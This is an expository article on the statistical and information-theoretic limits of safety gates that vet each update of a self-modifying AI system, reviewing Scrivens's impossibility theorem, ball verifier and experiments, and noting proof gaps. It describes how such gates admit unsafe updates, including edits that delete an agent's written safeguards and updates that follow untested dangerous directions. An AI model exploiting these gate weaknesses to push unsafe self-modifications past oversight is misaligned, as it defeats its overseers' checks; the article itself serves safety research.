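# Information limits on verifying safety across long sequences of self-modifying updates

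## Safety gates, error rates and evidence

A self-modifying AI system changes its own parameters, code, prompts or tools as it operates. Each proposed change is called an update. Accepted updates persist, and the changed system may propose the next one, so a harmful update can remain in place for a long time and affect everything that follows. Many designs therefore include a safety gate, an automatic or human procedure that accepts or rejects each update before it is adopted. A gate may judge thousands of updates over a system's life, so even rare errors can matter. Whether the total risk stays bounded depends on how often the gate errs, how its errors accumulate, and how much evidence about safety it receives.

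### The update loop

A proposer, often the system itself, generates a changed version called the candidate. The gate gathers evidence about the candidate, usually by running it beside the incumbent, the version now in use. If the gate accepts the candidate, it replaces the incumbent; otherwise the incumbent stays. The process then repeats. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, add that the choice of gate affects which candidates are proposed later, because the proposer works from the record of earlier rounds.

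In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) uses "oracle" to mean a procedure, such as exhaustive simulation or formal proof, that would settle whether a candidate is safe. Running the oracle on every update would take too many resources, so the gate has to rely on a less demanding test.

The loop already exists. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave a language model with 27 billion parameters a programming session in which it could inspect its own weights and write a program to alter them, with no training step. Each generation produced eight candidates. The gate scored every candidate on 500 hidden mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem, and adopted the highest scorer if it beat the current model. The edited model then wrote the next edits. Over five generations the gate accepted four edits, and accuracy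 rose by 2.50 percentage points on the gate's own problems and by 1.45 points on a separate test set. One of the four edits was accepted for a gain of 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000, which could easily be chance.

In a similar experiment, described in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the software tested each edit once on reserved problems. The model that had proposed the edit then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. Every session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

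Developers more commonly leave the model unchanged and let it rewrite its harness, meaning the prompts, notes and tool rules around it. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) names five such systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and GEPA, and reports that most keep a rewrite only if the new harness beats the old one on a batch of tasks. At the scale of a whole laboratory, people are still involved. Several leading developers report that AI generates most of their new code, but *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can retain useful changes, but that existing studies do not establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

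The automatic gates in these experiments mostly measure task performance. A higher mathematics score is not evidence that a model has stayed safe, so *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats selection and commitment as separate steps and does not assume that an accepted change improves safety. A gate that tests for safety has the same structure, and the same arithmetic applies to its errors, but good evidence of safety is harder to get than good evidence of task performance.

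### Two acceptance rates

A gate can err by accepting an unsafe update or by rejecting a safe one. The false acceptance rate, δ, is the probability that the gate accepts an update given that the update is unsafe. The true acceptance rate, or TPR (for "true positive rate"), is the probability that the gate accepts an update given that the update is safe. Both rates are 0 for a gate that rejects every update and 1 for a gate that accepts every update.

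Suppose the gate reduces its evidence to a single score, measured in standard deviations. The scores of unsafe updates form a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of safe updates form a bell curve of the same width centred on 1. The distance between the centres is the separation, Δ, so here Δ = 1. The curves overlap heavily, so many unsafe updates score higher than many safe ones. The gate accepts every update that scores above some threshold. With the threshold at 0, it accepts half of the unsafe updates (δ = 0.5) and 84% of the safe ones (TPR = 0.84). Raising the threshold lowers δ but also lowers TPR, because every range of scores contains both safe and unsafe updates.

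Now plot δ along the horizontal axis and TPR up the vertical axis, and let the threshold slide. The line this traces is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from wartime radar. It leaves the bottom left corner, where the gate rejects everything, climbs steeply, then bends over and flattens towards the top right corner, where the gate accepts everything. A gate that ignored its evidence and tossed a weighted coin would lie on the straight diagonal between those corners. For two bell curves of equal width, Scrivens gives the formula

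TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, and Φ⁻¹ looks up x from the share. For δ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(δ) is −2.33. Adding a separation of 1 gives −1.33, and 9.2% of the bell curve lies below that point.

| False acceptance rate (δ) | TPR at Δ = 1 | TPR at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 39% | 96% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 24% |

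At a separation of 1, lowering δ from 1% to 0.1% makes the system reject four-fifths of the safe updates it would have adopted at 1%. A wider separation makes this loss much smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

For a given δ and the same evidence, no acceptance rule has a higher TPR than one based on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the update is safe than if it is unsafe. The gate should accept an update whenever this ratio exceeds a cut-off k, chosen to produce the required δ. This rule applies a lemma that Neyman and Pearson proved for tests in general in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933).

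The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival rule that has the same δ, setting aside the evidence on which both accept. The remaining evidence that each rule accepts has the same total probability under "unsafe". But the evidence that only the likelihood-ratio rule accepts is at least k times as probable under "safe" as under "unsafe", while the evidence that only the rival accepts is at most k times as probable. The rival is therefore no more likely to accept a safe update. With two equal bell curves, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a plain threshold on the score was already the best rule, and the table shows the best a gate can do with that evidence. A gate needs better evidence to reach a higher curve, because changing the threshold only moves it along the same one.

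Neyman and Pearson wanted rules under which, "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", without a guarantee for any single case. They left the balance between the two errors to the user, recalling Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner. Their lemma applies when both probability laws are completely specified, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* calls testing a simple hypothesis against a simple alternative. A developer who has seen few unsafe updates knows little about how such updates score, so a real gate will probably fall short of the best curve.

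So and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind. Their proposer deleted written safeguards from an agent's instructions while another safeguard still covered the same harm. A strict significance test accepted about 5% of these deletions and only 8% of edits that truly raised task success by 7.5 percentage points. A looser setting accepted 17% of the deletions and 54% of the useful edits. A greedy gate, which accepts any higher score, accepted 63% of the deletions and 96% of the useful edits. The deletions did not make the agent unsafe immediately, so their acceptance rate is only analogous to δ.

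### How errors accumulate

Even a gate with a δ of 1% will accept an average of five out of 500 unsafe proposals. If its errors are independent, the probability that it rejects all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

Independence affects the first of those numbers but not the average. If the 500 proposals are copies of one flawed update, and the gate always gives the same verdict on the same input, there is a 99% chance that it accepts none and a 1% chance that it accepts all 500, so the average is still five. Real proposals from one proposer are probably somewhere between independent and identical, since a system that keeps making the same kind of mistake will keep testing the same blind spot in the gate.

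The union bound gets round the problem. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. (Where events overlap, the sum counts the overlap more than once, so it can only come out too large.) If δₙ is the false acceptance rate at the n-th update, then

P(at least one unsafe acceptance) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

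If each of 500 updates has a 1% error rate, the rates sum to 5, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. At 0.01% each, they sum to 0.05, so the risk over the whole sequence is at most 5%. This sum is the risk budget, B. The bound requires each δₙ to be the true error rate for that update, accounting for whatever the proposer has learned from earlier verdicts. A rate measured once on old proposals may not meet this requirement.

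If the number of updates is fixed, the risk budget can be split equally among them. A system with no planned end needs error rates that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum (a summable series). For example, if the error rate allowed on update n is δₙ = 0.03/n², the gate is allowed 3% on the first update, 0.03% on the tenth and three in a million on the hundredth. These rates add up to less than 0.05, so lifetime risk stays below 5% even if the updates never stop. With δₙ = 0.03/n, the rates still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without bound.

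A constant error rate fails for the same reason. However small the rate, its sum over enough updates exceeds any budget. If errors are independent and unsafe proposals keep coming, the chance of never accepting an unsafe update falls towards zero. Disaster is not inevitable, as the example of the identical copies shows, but a constant rate cannot guarantee that the total risk stays within the budget.

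A finite sum also doesn't guarantee that the system never accepts an unsafe update. Scrivens requires a finite sum, together with true acceptance rates that sum to infinity (he calls the pair the dual conditions), and at one point describes the finite sum as making the system "almost surely safe", which in probability theory means safe with probability 1. But if errors are independent and no single rate equals 1, a finite sum gives only some positive probability of never accepting an unsafe update. The size of the sum matters too, because a sum of 5 leaves that probability at 0.7% or less if every proposal is unsafe.

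### The share of proposals that are unsafe

The rate δ is the fraction of unsafe updates that the gate accepts, so the number it accepts also depends on how many are proposed. If a fraction p of N proposals is unsafe and δ is constant, the expected number of unsafe acceptances is N × p × δ. With 10,000 proposals, 5% of them unsafe, and a δ of 1%, the expected number is five. If only one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, it falls to 0.1. Summing δ over all updates treats every proposal as unsafe. This is cautious, and it avoids the need to know p, which would take oracle labels to estimate and may drift as accepted updates change the proposer.

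The fraction of accepted updates that are unsafe differs from δ because it also depends on how many proposals are unsafe. With δ at 1% and TPR at 9.2%, as in the table, about 0.6% of accepted updates are unsafe when 5% of proposals are unsafe. This rises to 49% when 90% of proposals are unsafe. Gao and colleagues report a similar measure, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement, which averaged 45.59% under a greedy gate and 2.78% under their statistical gate. Both figures concern task scores, and neither is a δ.

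### Measuring evidence

Four standard quantities describe how much information a gate can get from its evidence. The example for three of them is a test that a safe candidate passes with probability 3/4 and an unsafe one with probability 1/2.

**Likelihood ratio.** This is the quantity in the Neyman–Pearson rule:

L(x) = P(x if safe) / P(x if unsafe).

A pass has a ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and a failure has a ratio of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Ratios from independent tests multiply, so eight passes and two failures give 1.5⁸ × 0.5², or about 6.4. Multiplying the odds of safety before testing by this combined ratio gives the odds after testing. If 95% of proposals are safe, the odds rise from 19 to 1 before testing to about 122 to 1 after those ten tests.

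**Kullback–Leibler divergence.** This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken here over what safe updates produce:

D = Σ P(x if safe) × log L(x).

Base-2 logarithms give the divergence D in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the coins, D = 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits per test. Information from independent tests adds up, so twenty tests supply about 3.8 bits, which corresponds to a typical likelihood ratio of roughly 14. Averaging over unsafe updates instead, with the ratio inverted, gives about 0.21 bits per test. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is Δ²/2 nats, so a separation of Δ = 1 supplies half a nat per update.

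**Mutual information.** This is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from seeing another. With X for the true label and Y for the test result,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty and equals one bit for a fair coin. If safe and unsafe candidates are equally common, the label starts with one bit of uncertainty, and a single test removes about 0.05 bits of it. If only one candidate in a hundred is unsafe, the same test removes about 0.002 bits on average, because there was little uncertainty to remove. Mutual information therefore depends on the mix of proposals as well as on the test.

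**Channel capacity.** A channel is anything that takes an input and returns a possibly garbled output. Its capacity is the most mutual information it can carry per use, over all possible mixes of inputs:

C = max I(X;Y).

Suppose someone calls out the face of a coin over a bad telephone line, and the listener mishears each face as the other 11% of the time. The line's capacity is 1 − H(0.11), or about half a bit per call, reached when heads and tails are equally common. If a gate's evidence is the output of such a channel and the true safety label is the input, the channel's capacity is an upper limit on the average information about safety that one use can provide, whatever mix of updates the proposer sends.

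## A classifier that judges every change to a model's parameters

A gate can gather evidence about an update from the new parameters. It reduces them to numerical features, such as the average size of the weights, and passes these to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, here "safe" and "unsafe". Scrivens set out to show that no gate of this kind can keep its lifetime risk finite while accepting improvements forever. His main proof is correct under its assumptions. How much it rules out depends on how often the evidence about a single update is extremely strong, and his summaries mostly leave out this dependence.

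### The dual conditions

With TPRₙ for the true acceptance rate at the n-th update, Scrivens's two conditions are that

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The error total is the expected number of unsafe updates the gate would accept if every proposal were unsafe. The acceptance total is the expected number of safe updates it would accept if every proposal were safe. If the acceptance total is finite, the system will almost certainly stop improving eventually. Requiring an infinite total also rules out a gate that stays safe by rejecting everything. Scrivens defends this requirement as the weakest useful one because it doesn't demand any particular rate of improvement, and TPR may fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. He considers any fixed target, such as 1,000 accepted updates, arbitrary because the system could always run for longer.

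A gate that accepts a constant fraction of safe updates will eventually exhaust any fixed risk budget. For example, if the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves one standard deviation apart (Δ = 1), a gate that accepts 10% of safe updates also accepts 1.1% of unsafe ones, so it exhausts a risk budget of 1 after 89 updates.

Neither condition depends on how much an update improves the system, so an endless series of trivial improvements passes, while a thousand large ones followed by a halt does not. Zhang and Li's self-editing model adopted four edits in its whole run, so a finite number of edits might still allow substantial change.

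### Why a power-law schedule fails

The theorem covers power-law schedules, which have the form δₙ = c/nᵖ, where c is a constant and p is greater than 1. An example is 0.03/n². The theorem assumes that evidence from safe updates follows one distribution and evidence from unsafe updates follows another, and that neither distribution changes between steps. It also assumes that an unsafe update can produce any evidence a safe update can, and that very high likelihood ratios are rare enough, in a sense that the proof makes exact.

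Let L be the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and let A be the set of evidence that the gate accepts. Weighting each unsafe update by L turns the true acceptance rate into an average over unsafe updates:

TPR = E₋[L × 1_A],

where E₋ means the average over unsafe updates, and 1_A equals 1 if the gate accepts and 0 if it rejects.

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any α greater than 1,

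E[f × g] ≤ (E[f^α])^(1/α) × (E[g^α′])^(1/α′), where 1/α + 1/α′ = 1.

Put L for f and 1_A for g. Raising 1_A to a power changes nothing, because it is always 0 or 1, and its average over unsafe updates is simply δ. The result is

TPR ≤ C × δ^β, with β = 1 − 1/α and C = (E₋[L^α])^(1/α).

C is finite only if L^α has a finite average over unsafe updates. (Scrivens phrases this as a finite Rényi divergence of order α, which is a rescaled logarithm of that average.)

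If the schedule is δₙ = c/nᵖ, then TPRₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). These bounds have a finite sum if pβ is greater than 1, which happens when α is greater than p/(p − 1). The proof therefore requires L^α to have a finite average for some α above this threshold, which is higher for slower schedules. The threshold is 2 for p = 2, 3 for p = 1.5, and 11 for p = 1.1.

Bell curves meet all of these conditions because every power of L has a finite average under them. At Δ = 1, choosing α = 3 gives β = 2/3 and C = e, or about 2.72. The bound at δ = 1% is then 12.6%, compared with a true value of 9.2%. With the schedule 0.03/n², which keeps lifetime risk below 5%, the bounds add up to 0.95, so even if every proposal were safe, the classifier would accept fewer than one on average over an infinite life.

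The inequality for a single update is not new, as Scrivens acknowledges. It appears as "probability preservation" in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), a paper on how much published statistics reveal about individuals. The paper also explains why the choice of α matters. As α approaches 1, the divergence shrinks, but so does the exponent in the bound. Scrivens's contribution is to connect the two infinite sums.

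Since the inequality holds for any acceptance set A, a more sophisticated decision rule doesn't help. An ensemble that accepts only when all its classifiers agree still has a single acceptance set. A gate that adjusts its threshold as it learns still operates at points on or below the same ROC curve. Scrivens also extends the theorem to distributions that drift, if their Rényi divergence stays below a fixed limit. He gives the extra requirement as p > α, but this looks like a slip, since pβ > 1 rearranges to p > α/(α − 1), the same condition as before.

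### The ceiling for a finite number of updates

Real systems run for a finite time, and for them Scrivens has a more useful result. Suppose the gate must judge N updates with a risk budget B. The best ROC curve bends downwards, so the average of its heights at several error rates is never greater than its height at the average rate (Jensen's inequality). The gate therefore does best by giving every update the same error rate, B/N, and the most safe acceptances it can expect is

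N × TPR(B/N).

For bell curves with Δ = 1 and B = 1, this comes to about 9 acceptances in 100 updates, 18 in 1,000, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in 1,000,000. Increasing the number of updates from 100 to 1,000,000 increases the acceptances less than tenfold.

A budget of 1 is generous because it allows one expected unsafe acceptance if all the proposals are unsafe. A budget of B = 0.05 does limit the lifetime risk to 5%, but the ceiling is then 1.1 acceptances in 100 updates and 7.6 in a million updates.

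These figures are also pessimistic in one respect. They calculate how much of the budget is used as if every proposal were unsafe, then count acceptances as if every proposal were safe. If a developer somehow knew that only 1% of a million proposals were unsafe, they could set δ to 0.01% and still expect just one unsafe acceptance. The gate would then accept about 3,200 safe updates. The number of safe updates accepted would still grow slowly, because a known share of unsafe proposals has the same effect as a larger budget.

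The ceiling holds for every way of dividing the budget, but its formula uses one ROC curve throughout. A gate that received better evidence about later updates could therefore exceed it, although Scrivens presents the ceiling as valid even when the distributions change.

### How the tails decide the outcome

Suppose first that the likelihood ratio can never exceed some number M. Then the average that defines TPR is at most M times δ, and adding up over all updates gives

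TPR₁ + TPR₂ + … ≤ M × B.

This impossibility result is stronger than Scrivens's theorem and has a one-line proof. It applies to every schedule with a finite sum, whether or not it is a power law. If safe candidates pass a test with probability 3/4 and unsafe ones pass with probability 1/2, M is 1.5. For a gate that runs this test once per update and has a budget of 1, the expected number of safe updates it accepts is therefore at most 1.5, however many updates it judges. Running twenty independent tests per update raises M to about 3,300. Such a limit exists whenever the set of possible test results is finite and unsafe updates can produce all of them, but it may be too high to matter in practice.

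Researchers in differential privacy, which concerns releasing statistics without exposing anyone's data, work with the same trade-off. Their two hypotheses are that a person has one secret or another, and a good mechanism makes these hard to tell apart. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the privacy guarantee in terms of the two error rates of a hypothesis test. In its strict form, the guarantee caps the likelihood ratio at e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, achieves such a cap, but adding bell-curve noise does not.

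With bell curves, L grows without limit as the score rises, and some schedules satisfy both conditions. One is δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), starting at n = 2, which has a finite sum even though it shrinks more slowly than any power law with p above 1. For small δ, the ratio of TPR to δ grows roughly as exp(Δ√(2 ln(1/δ))), which eventually exceeds any power of ln n. TPRₙ therefore eventually exceeds 1/n, and since the sum of 1/n is infinite, so is the sum of TPRₙ.

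Scrivens concedes that the best classifier may meet both conditions under this schedule, and he attributes the gap in his proof to Hölder's inequality. No other technique could close the gap, because both sums do behave as required. The practical gain is tiny, however. Scaled to a budget of 1, the schedule yields about nine safe acceptances in a million updates, compared with 87 from dividing the budget equally.

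Whenever the likelihood ratio has no upper limit, some schedule satisfies both conditions. One such schedule divides the updates into blocks and, in block k, accepts only evidence with a ratio above 2ᵏ, so TPR is more than 2ᵏ times δ. Each block lasts until its true acceptance rates add up to at least 1. That sum is less than 2, so the block's error rates add up to less than 2/2ᵏ. Over all the blocks, the error rates total less than 2, while the true acceptance rates add up without limit because each block contributes at least 1. Starting from a later block makes the total error smaller. However, the blocks become very long, and for bell curves with Δ = 1, the tenth block lasts about 16 billion updates.

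A different distribution changes the practical picture as well. Let the scores of unsafe updates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and those of safe updates one with mean 2. An unsafe update scores above a threshold t with probability e^(−t), and a safe one with probability e^(−t/2), so

TPR = δ^(1/2).

With the schedule δₙ = n^(−1.5), the errors add up to about 2.6. The true acceptance rates are n^(−0.75), and their sum is infinite. The gate therefore satisfies both conditions with a power-law schedule whose p is above 1 and two distributions that overlap everywhere.

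The example is consistent with Scrivens's theorem because it fails one of the theorem's hypotheses. For p = 1.5, the proof needs L^α to have a finite average for some α above 3, but here the average is already infinite at α = 2. The theorem applies to this evidence only if p is above 2, and for those schedules the acceptance total is finite. But his abstract presents power laws as the practically relevant case and does not mention the condition on the tails, so a reader could easily think the result covers all power laws.

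The example does contradict Scrivens's second proof, which avoids Hölder's inequality. For each safe update, let u be the probability that an unsafe one would look at least as safe. Under the schedule c/nᵖ, the gate accepts an update with a given u only if c/nᵖ is at least u, so only among the first (c/u)^(1/p) updates. The average of this count over safe updates bounds the total number of acceptances. For bell curves the average is finite, and at Δ = 1 and p = 2 it gives a bound 13% tighter than Hölder's. Scrivens states the result for every p above 1, provided that L^α has a finite average for some α above 1. Exponential evidence meets this condition with α = 1.5, yet at p = 1.5 the average count is infinite. The second proof therefore needs a stronger condition on the tails, as the first does.

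The table compares the ceiling for three kinds of evidence, with a budget of 1. In each case, the average scores of safe and unsafe updates differ by one standard deviation of the unsafe scores.

| Evidence | Highest likelihood ratio | Ceiling, 100 updates | Ceiling, 1 million updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, shifted | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Bell curve, shifted | No limit | 9.2 | 87 |
| Exponential, means 1 and 2 | No limit | 10 | 1,000 |

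After 100 updates, the ceilings for the bell-curve and exponential gates are almost equal. After a million, they differ by a factor of more than ten, because the exponential ceiling grows as the square root of N. Scrivens calls his finite ceiling universal, which is true of the formula N × TPR(B/N). But the claim that acceptances grow more slowly than any power of N holds for bell-curve evidence and not for exponential evidence.

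The separation Δ therefore can't settle the question. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) treats the whole trade-off curve between the two kinds of error as the complete description of how hard two distributions are to tell apart. For a gate with a long life, the extreme corner of that curve near δ = 0 matters, and a few hundred labelled updates are too few to estimate that corner. Scrivens checked his bound on eight families of distributions other than the bell curve, including Laplace, Student's t and mixtures of bell curves. But if safe and unsafe updates differ by a simple shift, Laplace and Student's t have a capped likelihood ratio, which makes them harder for the gate than bell curves. The families he names don't include the exponential case, where the gate does better.

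### Whether the exponent is the best possible

Scrivens also claims that β is the largest exponent for which the bound TPR ≤ C × δ^β holds. For bell curves he chooses α = 1 + 2/Δ², which gives an exponent of 2/3 at Δ = 1, and he supports the claim by calculating how the likelihood-ratio rule performs.

The calculation instead shows that the true TPR falls faster than the bound as δ shrinks, with an effective exponent that rises towards 1. For bell curves, any exponent below 1 is valid if the constant is large enough. For instance, choosing α = 10 gives TPR ≤ 90 × δ^0.9, which is tighter than 2.72 × δ^(2/3) once δ drops below about three in ten million.

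The appendix also misstates the constant C as exp(Δ²/2), which is 1.65 at Δ = 1, but the definition of C yields 2.72. With 1.65, the bound at δ = 1% would be 7.7%, which the likelihood-ratio rule exceeds by achieving 9.2%. The numerical checks seem to use the correct value.

A weaker version of the optimality claim is true, but it needs a different argument. Fix α, and consider all pairs of distributions for which the average of L^α stays below some limit. For any small δ, construct a pair in which one test result has probability δ for unsafe updates and K × δ^β for safe ones. That result contributes K^α to the average, however small δ is, so a suitable constant K keeps the pair within the limit. A gate that accepts only this result matches the bound up to a constant factor, so no exponent larger than β can work for all such pairs. However, the worst pair changes with δ. If a developer's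 evidence follows one fixed pair of bell curves, the probability of accepting a safe update falls faster than the bound as δ shrinks.

None of this affects the impossibility theorem, which requires only that the bound be valid. For error rates between one in a million and one in ten, Scrivens finds that the best classifier achieves between 10% and 90% of the bound, depending on the separation.

### Experiments with classifiers

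*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested real classifiers on a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. Each proposed update added a small random amount to every parameter. The oracle simulated the changed controller on a fixed set of trips and labelled it unsafe if the robot entered an obstacle. About 19% of the changes to a safe controller left it safe.

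He counts 18 gates, including three purpose-built ones that he ran for 500 updates. The simplest, a small neural network trained once on 200 labelled controllers, accepted 37% of unsafe updates and 42% of safe ones. A second copy, which retrained every 50 updates, rejected everything after update 42. This kept its error total down, but the acceptance condition is meant to exclude gates that do so by rejecting everything. The third combined a hand-written safety function with an adaptive boundary. It accepted 9% of unsafe updates and only 5% of safe ones, which is worse than accepting updates at random with a fixed probability.

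The other fifteen were standard classifiers, including logistic regression, random forests and deep neural networks. Each learned from 1,000 labelled controllers, represented by 13 summary statistics, all 240 raw parameters, or both. Their error totals ranged from 49 to 89 and their acceptance totals from 64 to 112. The highest ratio of TPR to δ was about 1.5, while the best of five earlier runs with only 300 labels reached 1.6. The deep networks classified every training example correctly but did poorly on new updates (one had an error total of 52 and an acceptance total of 66), so they had mostly memorised their examples.

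Scrivens attributes these failures to the overlap between safe and unsafe updates. For the 13 summary statistics that's plausible, since very different controllers can share the same averages. It can't be the explanation for the ten classifiers that received all 240 parameters. The oracle is deterministic, so each set of parameters is either safe or unsafe, and a gate that sees them all has, in principle, everything it needs for a perfect verdict. What those classifiers lacked was enough labels, or a good enough learning method, to find the boundary. The theorem doesn't apply to them. (The same fact explains how Scrivens's alternative gate, which accepts only small changes around a verified model, can have a δ of zero.)

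He repeated the comparison on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research: a reaching arm, a swimmer and a running figure called HalfCheetah. The controllers had between 496 and 1,824 parameters, and an update counted as safe if the average reward stayed above a threshold. Five classifiers, trained on 500 labelled updates per task, barely separated safe updates from unsafe ones. On HalfCheetah, all five accepted unsafe updates slightly more often than safe ones.

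The measured separations on these tasks were between 0.059 and 0.091. If the evidence followed bell curves that close together, a gate with a budget of 1 could accept, on average, fewer than two safe updates in a million updates. But the separation compares only the averages of the two groups, which may understate what a classifier could learn. If small changes in any direction are safe and large ones are unsafe, both groups have the same average, but a classifier could still separate them perfectly by the size of the change.

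Gates that briefly simulated each candidate before deciding did better. Scrivens adapted three of them from methods in safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error under safety constraints. They accepted safe updates at about three times the rate they accepted unsafe ones. When he allowed full simulations, two of the three accepted no unsafe updates, but they were then in effect running the oracle.

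Apart from the two purpose-built gates that adapted during the runs, the classifiers kept a fixed threshold and so a roughly constant δ. A constant δ eventually exhausts any budget, so even a classifier that accepted 99.9% of safe updates and 0.1% of unsafe ones would have failed the dual conditions. The failures therefore follow from the set-up and don't show what would happen if δ shrank over successive updates.

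A test on artificial data shows this. Scrivens drew safe and unsafe examples from bell curves with separations from 0.5 to 2.0. At a separation of 2.0, the best classifier had a δ of 0.185 and a TPR of 0.864, which put it almost exactly on the best possible ROC curve. He records it as a failure because δ is constant, so the error total over 500 updates would be about 92. If he had raised the threshold until δ was 0.002, the error total would have been 1. By his ceiling formula, a gate on that curve could still have accepted up to 95 safe updates.

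The closest thing to a test at chosen error rates is in the theoretical paper, where Scrivens trained four classifiers on 50,000 examples and compared them with the Hölder bound at six values of δ and three separations. The classifiers reached between 52% and 94% of the bound. This checks the single-update inequality, which had already been proved.

A direct test of the dual conditions would set a budget, tighten the threshold after every update and measure how quickly TPR falls. The obstacle is the number of labels this requires. To show with 95% confidence that δ is below 0.1%, a developer must test the gate on about 3,000 unsafe examples and find that it accepts none. Showing that δ is below one in a million takes three million, and each label requires a run of the oracle. In general, demonstrating the gate's error rate by update n takes at least on the order of 1/δₙ unsafe examples, so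 under any power law with p above 1, the number of labels must grow faster than the number of updates. Scrivens calculates a steeper requirement, with the training set growing in proportion to n^(2p), or the fourth power of the number of updates when p = 2, but his derivation treats a sufficient number of labels as a necessary one, even though a gate that rejects everything needs no labels.

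## A gate that accepts only small changes around a verified model

Showing that a classifier rarely errs takes many labelled unsafe updates. Scrivens's alternative, the ball verifier, needs none. It starts from one model that the oracle has found safe, and it accepts an update only if the new parameters lie within a fixed distance of that model's parameters. If the distance is short enough, no unsafe model lies within it, and the false acceptance rate δ is zero. Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rest on verification rather than classification. His geometric argument is correct, but most of his experiments estimate a quantity that he treats as known in the argument, and his comparison tests the ball verifier on much smaller updates than the classifiers.

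### Margin, slope and radius

In the earlier example of the simulated robot with the 240-parameter controller, let θ₀ be the parameters of a controller that the oracle has passed. The oracle runs this controller on a fixed list of trips and records the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle across all of them. This distance is the safety margin, m.

The gate also needs a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast the robot's path can change as the parameters change. For any parameters θ, on every listed trip and at every moment,

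distance between the two paths ≤ L × ‖θ − θ₀‖,

where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. The gate accepts θ if this distance is less than r = m/L. The accepted parameters fill a ball of radius r around θ₀.

If θ lies in the ball, its path differs from the old path by less than L × m/L = m at every moment. The old path stays at least m from every obstacle, so the new path can't touch one. Every accepted controller is therefore safe on the listed trips, and the gate only has to calculate a distance.

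For the 240-parameter robot, Scrivens tried 5,000 random controllers and kept the one with the largest margin, m = 0.326. He altered its parameters in 300 ways, measured how far the paths moved per unit of parameter change, and multiplied the largest ratio by 2.5 as a precaution. This gave L = 44.57 and a radius of 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073. All 200 controllers he drew at random from the ball were safe. He then proposed 500 updates, each of which added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00033 to every parameter. The gate accepted all 500, with no false acceptances. Each check took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the oracle.

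All 500 updates fitted in the ball because each started again from θ₀. A random update at this scale moves the controller by about 0.00033 × √240 = 0.0051, so three in a row would usually carry it out of the ball. A single ball can therefore meet both of Scrivens's dual conditions, with no errors and endless acceptances, while the controller never moves more than 0.0073 from θ₀. In a separate run with a larger ball, Scrivens let the controller follow the direction of steepest improvement for 200 steps. Its performance score rose by 2.95%, and the controller finished 95% of the way to the edge of the ball.

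The guarantee also covers only the listed trips. Suppose the list is a random sample of 100 trips from those the robot will face. If a controller chosen in advance passes all 100, its failure rate on new trips is below 3% with 95% confidence. Scrivens picked the best of 5,000 controllers on the same list, and a union bound over all 5,000 raises the figure to about 11%. So δ can be zero on the list and well above zero in use. Scrivens replies, correctly, that a classifier's guarantees are also limited to the distribution its training data came from.

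### How well the slope is known

The proof requires L to be large enough. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025), a paper on shrinking neural controllers, states the relevant theorem, that the smallest valid L is essentially the steepest slope anywhere, in any direction. An estimate of L from sampled slopes can therefore be too low but never too high, and multiplying it by 2.5 makes it large enough only if the true value is at most 2.5 times the estimate.

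In a space with many dimensions, random sampling may miss the steepest slope. Suppose the robot's path responds to parameter changes along only one direction. A random direction in 240 dimensions typically has about 6% of its length along that one, so the steepest slope found in 300 random tries would be only about a fifth of the true slope. Multiplying it by 2.5 would still give an estimate half as large as it should be. Testing random controllers inside the ball has the same weakness, because random changes rarely follow the dangerous direction, while an update chosen by an optimiser might follow it closely. Scrivens lists the lack of tests with adversarial updates as a limitation.

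He also calculated L from the network's equations, without sampling, for seven controllers of increasing size. Four of them show the pattern.

| Parameters | Estimated L | Calculated L | Radius from estimate | Radius from calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.6 | 54 | 0.063 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 11 | 141 | 0.026 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 9.1 | 1,849 | 0.035 | 0.00017 |
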